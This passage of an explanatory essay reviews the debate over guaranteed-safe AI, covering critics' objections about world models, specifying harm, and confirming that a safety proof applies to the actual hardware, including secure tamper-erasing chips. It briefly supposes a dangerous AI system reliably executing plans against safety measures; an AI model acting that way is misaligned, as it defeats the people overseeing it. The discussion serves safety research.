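Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. In many of the worst scenarios, an AI system carries out complex plans very reliably. If it can predict the world well enough to do that, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force, but a dangerous AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might follow. The dangerous system's world model also doesn't have to be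 one that people can read and audit.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, using the established models of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering, and don't need to verify whatever already exists. He also said his aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by preventing software from leaking its encryption keys, rather than to prove that an AGI would always behave well. This aim is close to ARIA's 2026 plan, and it avoids most of Dickson's examples because the model needed for the proofs contains far less biology and human behaviour.

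The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up modelling as it has sped up proof. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with theorem proving. But he noted that human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and he doubted that adding many more experts of human ability would make much difference soon. He expected major help only from superintelligent AI, if at all. The software proofs of 2026 suggest that he was too pessimistic about cyberattacks, themselves a serious AI threat. There is no comparable result for pandemics and misinformation, where part of the work is experiments and measurements that take time however clever the experimenter is.

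### Critics on the specification

Misinformation shows why the specification is a separate problem. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as a picture of a different event. Dickson points out that a chatbot's developers would need to define misinformation precisely enough to handle such cases, and to predict who would read each answer and what they would do with it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person who receives it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

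Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI reply that most approaches to AI safety have to define good behaviour somewhere, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also suggest specifying safety for the whole system. It is much easier to require that a self-driving car never hits a pedestrian than to define what counts as correctly recognising one in every possible image. AI can help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree.

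The last of these should save a lot of time. Suppose one draft rule for a grid counts any loss of power as harm and another counts only cuts of more than an hour. An AI system could immediately point out that a ten-minute cut might stop a ventilator, a case many people would miss in a long document. But somebody still has to decide what the rule should be, and for public infrastructure that may mean consulting regulators, companies and the people affected, which faster theorem provers won't speed up.

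Progress will therefore probably be quickest where people already agree on the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues call such cases "low-hanging fruit" and give the example of a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. They thought such partial successes could come quickly and be useful even if the more ambitious proposals failed.

### Checking that the proof describes the machine

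Even with a good model and specification, a buyer needs to know that the proof applies to the machine they are using. Dickson noted that a DNA synthesiser could have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect that its proof doesn't cover. Users of an online chatbot can't tell which system is answering them. He expected such guarantees to require continuous physical inspections, including access to hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to allow.

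Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to solve this with secure hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs and erases its encryption keys if anyone tampers with it. In 2023 they still listed the theory of such hardware and a formal account of how to detect tampering among the problems for other researchers to solve. Ammann treats the matter as open in the 2026 thesis, writing that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. With ordinary software, a company can compile and install the verified program itself, but the plan for AI chips depends on a worldwide industry standard, and manufacturers would then have to replace the chips already in use.
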